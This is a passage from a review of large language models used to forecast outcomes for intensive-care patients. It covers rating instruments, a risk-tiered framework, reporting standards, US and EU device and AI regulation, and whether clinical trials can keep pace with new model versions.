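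A more basic problem for prognosis is that none of IMPACT's 21 items compares a stated risk with what happened to patients. Raters judge whether a model avoids false certainty, but a rater reading one report cannot tell whether a stated risk of 70 percent should have been 35 percent. A group that included Yeh had already used IMPACT to score the reports in which GPT-4o explained XGBoost's forecasts, and those scores measured the writing. IMPACT could help a hospital choose between two explanations of a forecast once the hospital has validated the forecast in some other way.

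In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort uses of LLMs into three tiers by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse the decision, and how much independent judgment a clinician needs to act on the answer safely. The lowest tier includes drafting a discharge summary. The middle tier, in which a clinician must check the output against the record, includes summarising a complex case for the ward round. They place prognosis, triage, end-of-life decisions, drug doses and ventilator settings in the top tier, and consider LLMs inappropriate for these tasks outside governed research or controlled pilots.

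They also warn of "tier creep", in which a doctor starts with a harmless task and drifts into a dangerous one. For example, a doctor who asks for a summary of the night's events and then types "so what are her chances?" has moved from the middle tier to the top.

The framework is the consensus of its six authors, who describe it as a hypothesis to test. Their literature search ended in January 2025, before most of the studies of prognosis described here. They assign each use to a tier according to the consequences of an error, however capable the model is. That is sensible while nobody knows the error rates, but it leaves open what evidence would move a use to a lower tier. Doctors already use severity scores to help forecast deaths, and the consequences of a wrong score can be just as grave, but researchers have measured the scores' errors in hundreds of thousands of patients.

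### Reporting standards and what studies leave out

Four other standards cover different stages of the evidence.

| Standard | Used for | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Reporting studies of LLMs, including forecasts | Data, model version, prompts, evaluation, sharing of code |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the risk of bias in a prediction study | Participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, analysis |
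| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting the first small studies in live use | Users, workflow, errors and safety |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reporting randomised trials of AI | Version, inputs, how staff used the output, errors |

LLMs needed their own standard partly because they can give different answers to the same input, according to *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026), a paper on radiology. PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers built a model and 18 on how they tested it (*Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, 2026). CONSORT-AI adds 11 items to the general standard for trials (*Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, 2025).

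Most published studies would fail several of these requirements. Shi and colleagues applied PROBAST+AI to 41 papers on LLMs in critical care and judged most of them at high risk of bias in at least one area. Problems were most common in the analysis and included missing calibration, no proper internal validation and possible data leakage. Some studies also relied on information that a working ICU would not have in time. Only two of the 41 used prospective data according to the review's text, or three according to its table.

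Studies often leave out their prompts too. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) checked studies in kidney medicine against the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline and found that many left out details of the model and prompts, and few shared code or examined fairness. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026), none of the eight studies published its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for LLMs. Those studies come from other fields, but missing prompts are a particular problem for forecasts of death, because rewording a prompt can add dozens of false alarms.

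Reporting practice may be improving. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* (2026), the diagnostic study from Shenzhen, was published with a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist. A completed checklist makes a study easier to judge and repeat, but it does not show that the model is useful.

### The law in the United States and the European Union

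In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decisions and let that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A forecasting system that reads brain scans, as GPT-5 did in Kumamoto, is therefore not exempt. A tool that gives its forecast directly to a family is not exempt either.

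The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 2022 guidance on these conditions classed software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or supported a time-critical decision. Under the more lenient revision of January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This could cover some risk scores. Software for time-critical decisions remains a device because the doctor may not have time to check its reasoning.

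A forecast that helps decide within minutes who gets an ICU bed would almost certainly need FDA authorisation. One that informs a family meeting on the fourth day has a stronger case for exemption, but its maker would still have to show that doctors can review the basis of the forecast. That could be difficult, because the reasons an LLM writes may not reflect how it produced its percentage.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for "prediction" or "prognosis" of disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, and it moves to class III, the strictest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that informs decisions to limit life support could well fall into class III. An independent body must assess devices in class IIa or above before they are sold. Hospitals that build a device for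 their own patients face lighter requirements, but they must justify why no equivalent product on the market would do.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such an independent assessment. Makers of high-risk AI will have to manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and monitor the product after sale. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

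Under both systems, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A general chatbot whose developer does not offer it for medical purposes is usually not a medical device, even if a doctor asks it for a patient's chances of survival. The hospital's own rules are then the main safeguard.

### Whether trials can keep pace with new models

Developers release new models faster than hospitals can run trials. Ten units that each admit 1,000 patients a year would need a year to recruit 10,000 patients for a trial. Approval, follow-up and publication would add more time, and by then doctors would have access to better models than the one in the trial. If each version needed a full trial, hospitals would only ever use outdated models.

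In a consensus paper quoted in HealthExec's *AI in the ICU*, Cecconi and colleagues argue that AI in critical care keeps changing while most FDA approvals rest on a static evaluation. They prefer the EU's emphasis on continuous risk assessment and monitoring after sale. The FDA partly addresses this problem by letting a maker submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, those changes need no new application. This works for a company that controls its model but is harder for one that rents an LLM, because the developer may alter or retire it at short notice.

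Shi and colleagues hold that prospective studies of outcomes that matter to patients should come before routine use, and that good discrimination cannot replace those studies. Devanand and colleagues likewise want further evaluation before any high-risk use becomes routine. A newer model may rank patients better and still give percentages that are wrong for the hospital. Monitoring alone is also a poor safeguard for decisions about life support, because it may miss errors and detects others only after patients have died.

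Much of the disagreement is about which results carry over from one model version to the next. Accuracy does not carry over reliably, but it is the easiest to retest. A hospital with a reference set could check a new model on 1,800 past patients within days, then run it silently for a few weeks to catch technical faults. How doctors and families respond to a forecast takes far longer to measure, but it probably changes more slowly than the models do. If the hospital recalibrates every version so that outcomes forecast at 30 percent occur about 30 percent of the time, a trial of how doctors act on such forecasts should remain informative after the model changes.

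That argument is weaker if the system also shows written reasons. A new model may be only as accurate as the old one but write more persuasively, and doctors may then defer to it more. A hospital that replaced the model would need at least a small new study of how its doctors respond to deliberately wrong forecasts. A hospital that displayed only the recalibrated percentage could change models with less retesting, but it would lose the explanation, which is one of the main reasons to choose an LLM over XGBoost.
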